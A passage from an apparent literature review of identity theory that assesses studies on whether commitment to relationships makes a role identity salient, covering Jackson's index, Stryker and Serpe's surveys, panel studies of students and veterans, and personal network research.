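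### Jackson's index

A much older scale has "commitment" in its name but measures something else. *Measurement of Commitment to Role Identities* (Jackson, 1981) introduced it as an intended replacement for the Twenty Statements Test, in which people write up to twenty answers to the question "Who am I?" and which researchers had found hard to score. On Jackson's scale, people mark 23 statements true or false for a particular identity. About half the statements concern the identity's effect on activities such as reading, conversation and making decisions, and the rest concern its importance. The first statement, for example, is about making an effort to listen to or join conversations about the identity. The score is the number of answers that indicate commitment, from 0 to 23.

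In Jackson's first study, 309 college students each named one identity in seven areas of life, including family, work and religion. They ranked the seven by importance and checked the ranking by asking themselves whether they would give the identities up in that order, starting from the bottom. They then completed the index for their first and last identities, and 70 of them also completed it for their fourth. The average score was 17.8 for the first identity, about 14 for the fourth and 6.1 for the last. Scores were almost unrelated to self-esteem or to a tendency to give socially desirable answers.

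The second study compared the index with a rating of importance from 0 to 100, using four identities and 288 students. If both methods measure the same thing, a student's index score for an identity should correlate with their rating of that identity but not with their ratings of the others. Jackson found that the two methods correlated at 0.86 for religious identity, 0.57 for family, and 0.40 for both peers and romantic partners. Between different identities, the correlations ranged only from −0.07 to 0.11. Students who took the index again about two weeks later gave very similar answers, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.95.

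These are good results for a measure of how attached people are to an identity. Jackson defined commitment as the strength of a person's emotional response to an identity, and attributed the idea to Stryker. But Stryker's concept of commitment is based on relationships, and Jackson didn't check the index against any measure of relationships. The index's agreement with ratings of importance suggests that it measures something close to prominence.

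The results for religion show how much the definition of commitment matters. Index scores correlated at 0.74 with intrinsic religious orientation (valuing religion for its own sake), but at only 0.28 with extrinsic orientation (valuing it for other benefits, such as company). Jackson had predicted this pattern on the grounds that commitment implies inner motivation, but Stryker's definition gives no reason to expect it. The churchgoer who stays for his friends after losing his faith is highly committed in Stryker's sense, but would probably score low on much of the index.

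The index also measures more than importance. The students rated their family identity as more important than their peer identity (85.9 to 81.1) but scored higher on the index for peers (18.4 to 15.7). The statements about conversations and activities may explain this, since college students usually see more of their friends than of their parents. Those statements are also close to salience, so a researcher who used the index to test whether commitment leads to salience would be asking about conversation in both measures, and could expect some correlation even if the theory were false.

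Some newer commitment scales come from a separate tradition in developmental psychology, where "commitment" means that a young person has settled on a choice in an area such as education or work. *Improving Quantitative Measurement of Identity Exploration and Commitment Processes* (2026) gives recommendations for such scales. A teenager who has firmly decided to become a marine biologist can score high on one without knowing any marine biologists.

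## Surveys taken at one point in time

Several researchers have tested whether commitment goes with salience by asking the same people about both on the same day. Stryker and Serpe surveyed adults in Indianapolis, and others have since surveyed blood donors, teenagers at science camps, Californian families and university students. Most found that the more committed people were to an identity, the more salient it was. They agree less about which kind of commitment matters. Morris measured interactional and affective commitment separately and found that only one of them was related to salience.

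### Religion in Indianapolis

*Commitment, Identity Salience, and Role Behavior* is based on face-to-face interviews with 328 adults in 1978. Indiana University gives the survey's size as 300, which is probably rounded. The researchers drew an area probability sample, which means choosing places at random and then people within them. This represents a city much better than a sample of students would, but the survey covered only non-black residents aged 18 to 64. It therefore missed most members of the city's Black churches and everyone past retirement age, which matters in a study of religion.

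Stryker and Serpe analysed the answers with a path model, a set of equations based on a diagram in which the researcher draws arrows between quantities. One arrow ran from religious commitment to the salience of the religious identity, and another from salience to the time people spent in the religious role. The number on each arrow is an estimate of how much the second quantity rises when the first rises by one unit. In their later summary, Serpe and Stryker write that both numbers were positive and statistically significant.

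That summary doesn't give the size of the effect, and a significant effect can be small. In a sample of 328, a simple correlation of about 0.11 is significant at the usual 5 percent level but accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation. Religion was also a favourable identity for testing the theory, because a congregation supplies social ties, and some adults in a large city never go to church while others go three times a week. The same questionnaire asked about jobs, marriage and parenting, which might have been harder tests.

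Other researchers soon tested the hypotheses from the Indianapolis research on sport. *Sport Identity Salience, Commitment, and the Involvement of Self in Role* (1987) used a purposive sample, meaning one chosen deliberately instead of at random. Parr and Curry (1988), in *Comparing Commitment to Sport and Religion at a Christian College*, studied both identities in 149 women and 199 men. For sport, commitment and salience were related similarly in both sexes, although salience itself differed between them. The relationships were less consistent for religion.

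Religion gave the weaker result, which is a little awkward for the theory because its first successful test was on religious identity. But a Christian college is an unusual place to study religious identity. If most students are devout and most of their friends know them as devout, scores for both commitment and salience will bunch near the top. Suppose the two correlate at 0.50 across a whole city. Among people whose commitment varies only half as much, the same effect would produce a correlation of about 0.28. Parr and Curry thought that researchers needed better ways to measure identities when salience is high.

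### Skill, and a count of ties

People who are good at something, such as tennis, tend to keep the friends they make through it, and they may also enjoy bringing it up. So skill, or at least belief in one's skill, could make commitment and salience rise together even if neither affected the other.

Jon Hoelter (1983) tested commitment alongside role evaluation, people's own judgement of how well they performed a role. Among 378 respondents, both were associated with higher identity salience. This test is more demanding than the Indianapolis one because it compares people who rate themselves as equally good at a role but differ in commitment.

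It may even be too demanding. If commitment works partly through evaluation, as Frederick proposed, and that evaluation is a person's view of their own performance, then an equation that holds this view constant removes part of commitment's effect. For example, if commitment had a total effect of 0.40 on salience and 0.10 of that ran through evaluation, the equation would give an effect of only 0.30.

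Neither Stryker and Serpe's result nor Hoelter's shows whether the number of relationships matters. Callero's study of blood donors, published in 1985, provides better evidence. He analysed 658 questionnaires that donors had returned by post. Donors with a more salient donor identity had more social relationships based on being a donor. They were also more aware that other people expected them to donate, which fits the idea that an identity comes to mind more easily when other people keep treating someone as having it.

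Serpe and Stryker interpret Callero's measure as the number of relationships based on the donor identity, which makes this a test of interactional commitment. The measure concerns relationships that exist because of the role, so it is closer to Stryker's definition than the standard questions about time and money are. Blood donation also suits this test because the number of ties can vary a great deal among donors. One person can give blood for twenty years without learning another donor's name, while another goes with four colleagues and has lunch with them afterwards.

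The sample is less ideal because it consisted entirely of donors, and those who returned the questionnaire were probably keener than the rest. People with many donor friends are also more likely to be close to one of them, so a count of ties may partly reflect affective commitment. A keen donor may also persuade colleagues to donate, in which case the salient identity came before the ties.

### Science camps and Californian families

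Research on summer programmes for school students has concentrated on the quality of relationships. In *More than Ability*, Lee (2002) used survey responses from 320 students in science, mathematics and engineering programmes. Emotionally satisfying relationships centred on those subjects made students more likely to think of themselves in scientific terms and to take part in scientific activities. Lee estimated these effects with structural equation models, which combine a path model with a way to allow for error in survey answers.

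Serpe and Stryker summarise Lee's findings as showing that affective commitment goes with a more salient science identity and better academic performance. This is roughly right. But Lee's own summary refers to engaging in science activities, and a teenager who often builds robots can still get poor marks. Thinking of oneself in scientific terms also isn't quite the same as being likely to act on a science identity across situations. Callero treated self-definition and salience as separate variables.

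Lee surveyed the students more than once, so the data could in principle show what changed first. But Serpe and Stryker describe the effects as contemporaneous, meaning they link relationships and identity at the same moment. A second survey helps settle the direction of an effect only if the analysis links earlier answers to later ones.

The boys in Lee's sample illustrate why earlier answers matter. Lee found that boys were guided more than girls by an "internal compass" reflecting their past science identities and behaviour, while girls responded more to the programmes. A boy who arrives at camp convinced that he is an engineer will probably befriend other young engineers and go home with the same conviction. A survey on the last day would find both the friendships and the salient identity, but it would be a mistake to attribute the identity entirely to the friendships.

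In *Do Girls Change More than Boys*, Lee (2005) examined the difference between the sexes more closely, again with 320 summer programme students. This time the survey covered five areas: science and technology, computers, athletics and recreation, beliefs and interests, and arts and literature. Girls' identities changed more than boys' did. The girls became closer to the people they met and more involved with them, but a given amount of involvement affected both sexes similarly. Suppose that one extra point of closeness raises the salience of an identity by 0.3 points for everyone. If girls gain two points of closeness over the summer and boys gain one, salience rises by 0.6 points for the girls and 0.3 for the boys.

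This is encouraging for the theory, which applies the same rule to men and women. But the results varied with the type of activity and relationship, so the link between commitment and salience isn't equally strong in all cases.

*Which Kids Can 'Become' Scientists* (Lee, 1998), an earlier study, is much less relevant than its place in the literature suggests. Serpe and Stryker cite it alongside the later two when they write that commitment and salience sustain interest in science, but its main findings concern the gap between how students saw themselves and how they saw people in science. Among 433 students from ten programmes in 1995 and 1996, those with a larger gap were less interested in science, and the gap explained part of the difference in interest between girls and boys. These results fit Burke's idea that people act in line with the meanings they attach to themselves, but they provide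 little evidence about whether relationships make an identity salient.

In the largest survey of the group, interviewers telephoned 2,845 adults in five counties of southern California in 1993. Timothy Owens and Richard Serpe (2003) used the answers to study family identity among white, African American and Latino respondents. Serpe and Stryker count this among the studies that support the basic model, but neither of the specific findings they report is an estimate of how much commitment raises salience. One is that African Americans and Latinos had higher commitment to family than whites did. The other is that self-esteem raised the salience of the family identity equally for whites and African Americans but had no significant effect for Latinos. In a sample this large, a correlation of 0.04 would be significant, so support for the model could mean a very small effect.

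The difference in commitment is a reason for caution about Indianapolis, where the sample left out Black residents. It is also a reason to analyse the groups separately. If one group scores one standard deviation higher than another on both commitment and salience, and the two measures are unrelated within each group, pooling equal numbers from each would produce a correlation of 0.20. That correlation would come entirely from the difference between the groups.

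Serpe and Stryker list eight publications besides the Indianapolis chapter as support for the basic model, but four of them use the same 320 first-year university students. The support therefore comes from far fewer independent samples than papers, which makes it less persuasive as replication.

### Dinner or the exam

Morris gives the clearest numbers on the two kinds of commitment. When the 1,362 students in that survey named their two most important roles, 44 percent put a family or romantic role first and 33 percent put an academic role first.

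Morris measured interactional commitment by how often students said they spent time actively involved in each role, from once a year (1) to daily (6). For affective commitment, students rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the people they associated with in the role were very important to them. When they had to choose between the roles, 761 of the 1,330 students whose answers Morris could compare (57 percent) chose the first.

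Morris analysed the choice with logistic regression, which estimates how each answer changes the odds of choosing the first role while holding the other answers constant. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 57 percent corresponds to odds of about 1.34. An odds ratio is the number by which a one-point rise in an answer multiplies the odds, so a ratio of 1 means no change. A ratio of 1.50 would raise odds of 1.34 to about 2, or a 67 percent chance.

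The table gives the results from Morris's fullest model. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors, and the last column starts from the overall figure of 57 percent.

| A one-point rise in... | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Chance of choosing the first role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of people in the first role | 1.50 | 1.28 to 1.74 | 67% |
| Importance of people in the second role | 0.59 | 0.49 to 0.71 | 44% |
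| Time in the first role | 1.02 | 0.84 to 1.24 | 58% |
| Time in the second role | 1.00 | 0.84 to 1.18 | 57% |
| Importance of the first role itself | 1.67 | 1.28 to 2.18 | 69% |
| Importance of the second role itself | 0.52 | 0.39 to 0.70 | 41% |
| Sense of loss at giving up the first role | 1.12 | 0.99 to 1.28 | 60% |

The odds ratio of 0.59 means that the odds fall to 59 percent of what they were, a drop of 41 percent, not 59 percent as Morris writes. Similarly, the figure of 0.519 for the importance of the second role means a drop of 48 percent, not 52 percent as printed.

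The surveys give much better support for the claim that affective commitment predicts salience than for the claim that interactional commitment doesn't. Morris found no effect of interactional commitment, but Morris's question about time couldn't detect differences in the number of ties, so this null result is compatible with Callero's positive result for blood donors.

The answers about time probably didn't vary much either. Students who live on a campus are students every day, and many would also say they are sons, daughters or girlfriends every day. The margin of error in Morris's model suggests a standard deviation of only about half a point on the six-point scale for the first role. With so little variation, the survey can rule out a large effect of each extra point but not a modest one, since the interval runs up to a 24 percent increase in the odds.

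It is also unclear what time in a role is supposed to measure. The Indianapolis study used it as an outcome of salience, while Morris used it as a form of commitment that should lead to salience. Either way, it should correlate with salience, but in Morris's data the correlation for the first role was −0.008. Either the measures are poor or the theory has a problem here, and poor measures seem more likely.

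### People or the role itself

The result for affective commitment may instead reflect how much students cared about the role itself. For the first role, the importance of the people connected to it correlated at 0.44 with the importance of the role. Morris tested this explanation by adding the importance of both roles to the model, and most of the relationship remained. The odds ratio for the importance of the people in the first role fell from 1.57 to 1.40, then rose to 1.50 when the model also included a measure of self-awareness.

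This adjustment was probably incomplete, because 79 percent of the students strongly agreed that their first role was very important to them. A student who would be devastated to stop being a daughter and one who merely thought the role mattered a lot would have given the same answer. If the more devoted student also rated the people tied to the role higher, the estimated effect of those people would include some of the effect of her devotion to the role.

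The wording of the choice is a bigger worry. Morris illustrated it with a family dinner that would keep a student from studying for a test the next day. Family and academic roles were the two most common answers, so the example was very close to many students' own choice. A student who adores her parents might pick the dinner because she wants to see them or can't bear to disappoint them, even if her identity as a daughter isn't especially likely to come up in other situations. Her parents' importance to her would then lead directly to her choice of role, bypassing salience, the intermediate step the theory needs.

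Morris's question about a sense of loss was the closest to a question about exit cost, and it was only a weak predictor. But the question was about losing the role and didn't mention the people, so respondents could have read it as being about giving up a title, a routine or a scholarship.

Having each student choose between two roles has a considerable advantage over asking how likely they are to mention a single role. A student who gives high ratings to everything would rate the people in both roles highly, and the two effects would nearly cancel. Adding a point to both ratings multiplies the odds of choosing the first role by 1.50 × 0.59, or about 0.88, which is a slight decrease. So a general tendency to give high ratings can't explain why students favoured the role whose people they rated higher.

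### Which way the arrow points

A path model can't establish the direction of its arrows. Suppose a survey like the one in Indianapolis finds a correlation of 0.50 between commitment and salience, and 0.40 between salience and time in the role. If commitment affects time only through salience, commitment and time should correlate at 0.50 × 0.40, or 0.20. A researcher who found 0.20 would have a perfect fit, but a model in which time affects salience and salience affects commitment would fit equally well.

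The reverse chain would fit the data equally well. People who spent many hours at church for whatever reason would come to think of themselves as religious, and would then make friends there. A model in which salience came first, leading people both to make friends at church and to spend time there, would fit equally well too. All three models predict a correlation of 0.20, and a larger sample wouldn't help to choose between them. Stryker and Serpe put commitment first because of their theory, and the Indianapolis data were consistent with that order but didn't test it. Only studies that measure the same people repeatedly, or that change people's relationships and measure the effects, can do much more to establish the order.

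Surveys of this kind can still provide evidence against a theory. If the correlation between commitment and time had been 0.35, all three of these simple models would have failed. Callero found a similar result when predicting how many donations people had made six months after the questionnaire. Social relations helped to predict donations even when the equation included salience, which suggests that relationships affect conduct partly through something other than salience. A donor whose colleagues go every spring may simply go with them. But error in measuring salience could produce the same pattern, because other variables would then pick up some of its effect.

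Shared causes are a further problem. If sociability correlated at 0.6 with commitment and 0.5 with salience, it would by itself produce a correlation of 0.30 between the two. Social background is a less likely shared cause. Serpe and Stryker report that a 2005 analysis by Stryker, Serpe and a colleague found only weak effects of education, income, age, gender and ethnicity on commitment. If one of these correlated at 0.1 with commitment, it couldn't by itself produce a correlation above 0.1 between commitment and salience, however strongly it affected salience. Earlier attachment to the identity, like that of the boy who was an engineer before he reached the camp, is a more serious problem because it could strongly affect both.

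The remaining problem is that the same person supplies both answers. If a habit of answering in a certain way accounted for 20 percent of the variation in each score, it would produce a correlation of 0.20 between the scores, enough to be statistically significant in any of these samples. People may also try to be consistent. Someone who has just told an interviewer how much they would miss their fellow parishioners may feel they ought to say they would mention religion to a stranger. Answers about religion are particularly vulnerable to this, since some people overreport how often they attend services. Philip Brenner studied this overreporting in 2011 in connection with the importance of people's religious identity.

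A researcher could rule out people's answering habits as the reason the two measures are correlated by getting each measure from a different person. A man's parish priest could estimate how many members of the congregation he knows, and a colleague could report how often he brings up church at work. If the measures were still correlated, he might have made friends at church because he was already someone who talked about it.

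## Studies that followed the same people over time

Researchers can learn more about whether commitment comes before salience through panel studies, which question the same people more than once. Suppose two students are equally likely to mention rowing to a stranger in October, but one has ten friends at the boat club and the other has two. If by December the first student is more likely to mention it, the extra friends may be the reason, because the two students started out equally likely to do so. Researchers can also test the reverse by taking students with equal numbers of friends at the club in October and checking whether those who talked about rowing more have made more friends there by December. Panel studies have found effects in both directions.

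### The first semester at university

Serpe and Stryker had the same 320 first-year students fill in questionnaires three times during their first semester. The questions covered six identities: student, athletic or recreational, extracurricular, personal involvements, dating and family. Starting university is a good time to study commitment because the move separates people from their old teammates and choirs whether or not they have lost interest in sport or singing.

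Serpe's 1987 analysis of this panel found that commitment affects salience more than salience affects commitment. This favours Stryker's order, but one semester may be too short to compare the two effects fairly. New friends can change what a student talks about within days, but a new student who is keen on rowing has to attend the club for weeks before her interest leads to friendships. Also, if the answers about salience contained more random error than those about commitment, salience would look like the weaker cause even if the two effects were equally strong.

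Whether commitment or salience comes first may also differ between identities. First-year students are assigned to classes with other students but choose whom they date, so commitment more plausibly comes first for the student identity than for the dating identity. Stets and Serpe cite the 1987 analysis for the idea that people adjust to how open or closed their surroundings are to different selves. But Serpe and Stryker report only one overall comparison of the two effects, which could hide a reversal for one or two of the six identities.

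Serpe and Stryker's 1987 paper comes closer to testing what happens when relationships end. Students who re-established their earlier kinds of relationships at university kept the same structure of identities. For those who couldn't, the identities concerned became less salient. For example, a school swimmer who joins the university squad would go on mentioning swimming, while one who finds no squad would mention it less. Stryker's argument predicts this, and because the move disrupted the old ties, fading interest is a less likely reason for their loss. Fading interest could still explain why some students didn't replace those ties, since keen swimmers look harder for a squad. Students who had no chance to replace a tie, such as swimmers whose university has no pool, would therefore be better evidence than students who didn't try.

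The family identity was a special case because students living away from home couldn't easily act on it. In 1993 Serpe and Stryker reported that students who had strong family ties before university were much more likely to form new relationships that were similarly close. Some of the commitment that students develop at university therefore depends on what they or their families were like before they arrived, as well as on who happens to live near them.

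Serpe also found in analyses of this panel that the two kinds of commitment have separate effects on salience. Serpe used the panel again in *The cerebral self* (1991) to study thinking and planning, which Serpe and Stryker describe as having an effect beyond that of affective commitment. This suggests that close relationships make an identity salient partly for reasons other than worry and planning, since otherwise affective commitment would add nothing once thinking is accounted for. But salience could easily affect thinking instead, since a student who already sees himself as an athlete will spend more time planning his training.

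*Identity Salience and Psychological Centrality* (Stryker and Serpe, 1994) related commitment to both salience and prominence for four student roles. For the academic and personal involvement identities, salience and prominence were independent. Commitment predicted both, and both predicted how much time students spent in the role. For the athletic and extracurricular identities, salience and prominence overlapped, so they explained much of the same variation in time. In both cases, salience was somewhat more closely linked to commitment.

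Stryker and Serpe could not clearly explain why the two measures overlapped for some identities and not others. Choice might be part of the reason, since students can drop sport if they stop caring about it but have to attend lectures whether they care or not. But students also choose their personal involvements, so choice wouldn't explain the result for those.

### A smaller panel in Northern Ireland

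Cassidy and Trew (2004), in *Identity change in Northern Ireland*, followed 124 young people through the same transition. They measured salience and both kinds of commitment for five identities: family member, friend, student, national and religious. Their regression analysis gave identity theory "some support", but the results for religious identity differed between Catholics and Protestants.

The sample was small for finding such differences. With 124 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.18 to be statistically significant, and in a group half that size it has to reach about 0.25. A modest effect of commitment could therefore be significant among Catholics and not among Protestants by chance. The difference could also be real, because the two communities may rely on church to different degrees for their friendships.

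Cassidy and Trew also found that the religious identity became more salient in absolute terms but not relative to the students' other identities. For example, if a student's score for religion rises from 4 to 5 while her scores for friend and student rise from 7 to 8, religion is still in third place. Stryker's theory concerns which identity a person will choose over another, so the ranking matters more for the theory than the score.

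### Joining a science programme

The most detailed figures come from the 892 American science students whose two kinds of commitment correlated at 0.70. They were part of a panel of 1,365 recruited through programmes that the US National Institutes of Health funds to help minority students into research careers. Of the 892, 71 percent were women, 43 percent were Black and 38 percent were Latino. The programmes are well suited to testing Stryker's idea because they give each student a network of other science students and require them to keep a science major, so a student who gave up science would also lose her place in the group.

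The researchers used four surveys, one each semester from autumn 2007 to spring 2009. They grouped students by whether they had entered a programme between the first two surveys, stayed in one, left one or been in none. They estimated how strongly each step in the theory led to the next, controlling for gender, ethnicity, major, year of study, university and whether the student had a faculty mentor. The table gives the main estimates in standard deviations. The programme rows compare students with those who were in no programme.

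| From | To | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a programme | Commitment, second survey | 0.462 |
| Staying in a programme | Commitment, second survey | 0.218 |
| Salience, first survey | Commitment, second survey | 0.233 |
| Salience, second survey | Salience, third survey | 0.382 |
| Commitment, second survey | Salience, third survey | 0.142 |
| Entering a programme | Salience, third survey | 0.357 |
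| Staying in a programme | Salience, third survey | 0.349 |
| Salience, third survey | Intention to do research, fourth survey | 0.380 |
| Commitment, second survey | Intention to do research, fourth survey | 0.112 |

All of these estimates were statistically significant. Students who left a programme were no more committed than those who had been in none, as the researchers had predicted. The estimate of 0.142 matters most for Stryker's argument. Among students whose science identity was equally salient at the second survey, one who was a standard deviation higher in commitment would score 0.142 standard deviations higher in salience half a year later, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 56th percentile. The effect is small, though it could accumulate if it recurred every semester.

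The estimate in the other direction, from salience to later commitment, is larger, at 0.233, but this doesn't show that salience is the stronger cause. The researchers had no measure of commitment from the first survey, so they couldn't compare students who started with equal commitment. Suppose commitment correlated at 0.4 with salience at the first survey, and at 0.5 with itself from one survey to the next. Salience would then predict later commitment at 0.20 even if it had no effect on it. Most of the 0.233 could therefore reflect friendships that students already had.

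The 0.142 has a similar but less obvious weakness. Suppose a lifelong love of science correlated at 0.6 with salience and 0.35 with commitment at every survey, and neither salience nor commitment affected the other. An equation that controlled only for earlier salience would still give commitment an effect of 0.14, because a single salience score is an imperfect measure of how much someone loves science. Researchers can address this by measuring both at several surveys and checking whether a student's salience rises after her commitment is unusually high for her. The analysis of the science students used commitment from only one survey, so it couldn't make this check.

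### How students came to join

The students were not randomly assigned to programmes. The researchers controlled for the salience of the science identity at the first survey, which removes one likely difference between those who joined and those who didn't, but not differences in earlier commitment. For example, a student who shares a flat with three trainees is more likely to hear about a programme and apply, and she would have scored high on commitment even without joining.

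The estimate for newcomers was about twice as large as the estimate for students who stayed in a programme. This is unexpected if programmes work by building relationships, because longer-term members should then be more committed. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so it may be chance. New members might also be unusually sociable in their first few months, or have been unusually eager to join. The researchers didn't record how long the continuing students had been enrolled, which makes it hard to choose between these explanations.

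A programme with twice as many qualified applicants as places could settle much of this by choosing students by lottery. The winners and losers would start with similar friendships and a similar love of science, so any later difference in commitment would be due to the programme. This alone would not show that commitment raised salience, because a programme changes much more than a student's friendships.

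### What programmes do besides making friends

The estimates suggest that most of a programme's effect on salience does not pass through measured commitment. Entering a programme raised commitment by 0.462, and each point of commitment raised later salience by 0.142, so the effect through commitment is 0.462 × 0.142, or about 0.07. The direct effect of entering was 0.357. Commitment therefore accounts for about a sixth of the total effect of entering, and about a twelfth for students who stayed in a programme.

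Part of the direct effect may be commitment that went unmeasured, because the questions didn't cover the number of relationships. If a programme doubled a student's number of scientific acquaintances without changing the hours she spent with them each week, her commitment in Stryker's sense would rise but her score would stay the same.

Doing science may also make a student's identity as a scientist more salient. Starr, Hunter and Dunkin (2020), in *Engaging in science practices in classrooms predicts increases in undergraduates' STEM motivation*, found that undergraduates who engaged in scientific practices in class came to identify more strongly with science and technology. Some of the training programmes required a summer of research, which gives a student more to tell a stranger about, even if she works alone. Official recognition could have the same effect, since a student with a place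 on a programme for future scientists has a reason to mention that she wants to become one.

Salience also accounted for only about a third of commitment's effect on the intention to do research. The effect through salience was 0.142 × 0.380, or about 0.05, and the direct effect was 0.112. A student may, for example, plan to go to graduate school mainly because her friends are going. Callero likewise found that blood donors' relationships predicted donations even with salience taken into account.

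The estimate from salience to intention is large partly because the salience questions ask about mentioning a wish to be a scientist, and a student who doesn't want to be one has no such wish to mention. Intention seems to be a reasonable guide to behaviour. Among 500 students who graduated after the fourth survey, those who went on to graduate school or scientific work had reported stronger intentions than those who left science.

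These estimates use a measure that merges interactional and affective commitment, so the study of 320 first-year students is still the better source on how the two differ, even though it had a smaller sample and covered a shorter period.

### Prominence as a link or a shared cause

The science students' love of science is close to what identity theorists call prominence. In 2014 Philip Brenner, Serpe and Stryker used three waves of data from the same panel of science students to test whether prominence or salience comes first, and concluded that prominence leads to salience. This makes sense because people tend to bring up what matters to them. The finding raises the question of how prominence fits with affective commitment.

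Close relationships may increase salience by increasing prominence. A student grows fond of the people in her laboratory, comes to feel that science is a large part of who she is, and so mentions it more. Alternatively, prominence could cause both the close relationships and the salience. A student who already feels that way about science grows fond of people who feel the same, but she would have mentioned science just as often without them.

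Adding prominence to an equation can't show researchers whether it carries the effect of affective commitment on salience or is a shared cause of both. Suppose affective commitment correlates at 0.4 with prominence and 0.3 with salience, and its estimated effect on salience falls to 0.1 when researchers hold prominence constant. If prominence carries the effect, the true effect of commitment is 0.3, and the equation has mistakenly removed two-thirds of it. If prominence is a shared cause, the true effect is 0.1 and the equation is right. Morris made an adjustment of this kind and most of the effect of affective commitment remained, which is reassuring under either interpretation.

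The two explanations matter less for identities where prominence and salience are only weakly related. Markowski and Serpe (2021), in *Prominence–Salience Combinations and Self-Esteem*, note that the link is strong in some cases and weak in others. In the 1994 analysis, commitment predicted the salience of the academic identity, but that salience was independent of prominence, so prominence can have neither mediated nor produced much of the relationship. The question remains open for athletes, because their salience and prominence overlapped. Answering it would require measuring affective commitment, prominence and salience in each of several surveys, and checking whether students' feelings about their teammates changed before or after their feelings about the sport.

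### When the relationships end

If an identity is salient because relationships depend on it, it should become less salient after those relationships end. Soldiers' return to civilian life looks like a good test of this, since it separates them from colleagues they may have lived with and risked their lives beside.

*You can take a person out of the military* (Grimell, 2024) draws on ten years of interviews with Swedish service members who had left the armed forces or were about to. Nineteen people were interviewed in 2013 and again over the next three years, and sixteen of them were interviewed once more in 2023. Grimell concludes that their military identity remained salient throughout. In 2023, many were firmer about military standards of work than in the earlier interviews, and complained that civilian colleagues made excuses or questioned their instructions.

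Most of the participants hadn't really left the military, so this is weaker evidence against Stryker than it looks. By 2023 five were on active service, and six had civilian jobs connected with defence or security, in some cases alongside part-time military roles. Only five had fully civilian lives, and three of those were retired. So for most of the group, relationships at work still depended on being a soldier or knowing how soldiers think.

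The case of Maria, a former officer who had been a civilian for ten years, is a much better test. She said her military identity still surfaced when deadlines were short and made her decisions more methodical. But Grimell interprets this mostly as using military skills rather than seeing herself as a member of the military. A former officer can plan a sales campaign like a military operation without telling anyone that she was an officer. Those who had fully left were also less inclined to see their military identity as inseparable from who they were, whereas John, who was still serving, said it was completely intertwined with his identity in general.

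Stryker's argument predicts that difference between Maria and John, although John may have gone back to the army because he already felt that way. Peter's history shows how this could happen. After many years as a civilian, he took a job with a company that works closely with the armed forces, and he said that his military identity was a big reason he had the job. The identity had outlasted his old ties and helped to produce new ones. It also helped that Sweden was rearming and that Russia's war in Ukraine had made military experience more valuable to employers.

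Ethier and Deaux (1994), in *Negotiating social identity*, followed Hispanic students through their first year at university and found that they maintained their ethnic identity by "remooring" it, or attaching it to new relationships at college. They resembled the students in Serpe and Stryker's panel who rebuilt their earlier relationships. The finding supports the idea that identities need social support, but it also means that people with a strong identity may seek out that support.

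A more recent panel study of Asian, Black, Latino and multiracial adults in the United States had a similar result. *Testing the stability and temporal order of People of Color Identity* (2026) found that identifying as a person of colour was associated with later shifts in solidarity with other people of colour, but not the reverse. This is only loosely relevant to Stryker's theory, which is about roles, whereas being a person of colour is membership of a social category. Solidarity is also an attitude that someone can hold without knowing any of the people concerned.

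Grimell describes commitment as the number and depth of a person's ties, but the study didn't measure either, and it has no interviews from the seven years before 2023. It is therefore unclear how much contact Maria kept with people from her regiment. To find out whether her military identity had outlasted her ties to them, a researcher would need to ask her each year which of them she still saw, and ask her colleagues how often she brought up the army.

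## Studies that mapped people's networks

Researchers can find out which of a person's relationships depend on an identity by having the person list those relationships. In a personal network survey, respondents first name people in answer to a question called a name generator. A common one is "Who have you discussed important matters with in the past six months?" Respondents then answer the same questions about each person they named, such as how they know the person and how close the two of them are. Finally, they go through the names in pairs and say whether the two people know each other.

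Researchers can also map a whole network, such as all the friendships in a school class, by questioning every member. This gives a fuller picture of the class but leaves out pupils' ties to people outside it, such as cousins and teammates. Identity theory deals with people who move between several groups, so mapping personal networks suits it better.

The last step takes a lot of work, because someone who names 10 people has 45 pairs to consider and someone who names 35 has 595. CCWT (2023), a research centre at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, notes that researchers often cap the number of names to make the task easier, but that this tends to over-represent close relationships. Suppose Ruth, the hospital pharmacist, has 30 colleagues and 5 relatives in her network, so 86 percent of it comes from work. If she can name only 10 people and starts with her family, 50 percent of her list comes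 from work.

### Walker and Lynn's result

Walker and Lynn (2013), in *The Embedded Self*, used personal networks to test whether ties to other people make student, religious and work identities salient. They pointed out that the main theories of the self treat it as rooted in relationships, yet hardly anyone had studied how the structure of a person's network affects it.

For each identity, Walker and Lynn considered what proportion of a person's ties were to people known through the role, and how strong those ties were. The proportion resembles interactional commitment and the strength resembles affective commitment. They also considered embeddedness, or how closely the people known through the role were tied to the rest of the person's network. Embeddedness predicted salience, but the proportion and strength of ties did not. They concluded that their study did not support the idea that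 salience comes from people's social and emotional attachment to the groups they know through a role.

To illustrate the difference, suppose Helen and Martin go to the same church and each names eight people. Both name the same four church friends and rate each of them 7 out of 10 for closeness. Each person's other four are a spouse, a sibling, a neighbour and a colleague. The table lists which of those four the church friends know.

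| Church friend | Knows in Helen's network | Knows in Martin's network |
|---|---|---|
| Grace | Spouse, sibling, neighbour | Nobody |
| Peter | Spouse | Nobody |
| Amina | Spouse, neighbour | Nobody |
| Joe | Colleague | Nobody |

Half of the people in each network are from church, and Helen's and Martin's ties to their church friends are equally strong. But Helen's church friends have 7 of the 16 possible links to the rest of her network, while Martin's have none. If Walker and Lynn are right, Helen's religious identity should be more salient than Martin's.

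Walker and Lynn describe embeddedness as the breadth of a role-based group's access to the rest of the network. This suggests an alternative to counting links, which is to count how many of the other people in the network at least one church friend knows. By this measure, Helen scores 4 out of 4 and Martin scores 0. Helen would still score 4 if Grace were the only church friend who knew Helen's spouse, sibling, neighbour and colleague, but Helen's score would drop to 0 if Grace then left the network.

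### Why embeddedness might matter

Embeddedness could help explain why people carry an identity into situations where no relationship depends on it, which is the weakest step in Stryker's argument. Helen sees her church friends outside church. When Grace comes to a birthday party for Helen's husband, Helen is there as a churchgoer as well as a wife, and someone may well ask about the church roof. So she gets practice at thinking of herself as a churchgoer in many more situations than Martin does, even if she would lose nothing by leaving the church.

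Helen may also find church easier to bring up because of the people she talks to. One of the usual salience questions is about meeting a friend of a close friend. That person may already know Grace, which makes church an obvious topic. Helen would then be more likely to mention her religion, so the identity would be more salient by Stryker's definition. But this would be because of whom she meets, and she might say no more about church than Martin if both were talking to strangers on a train.

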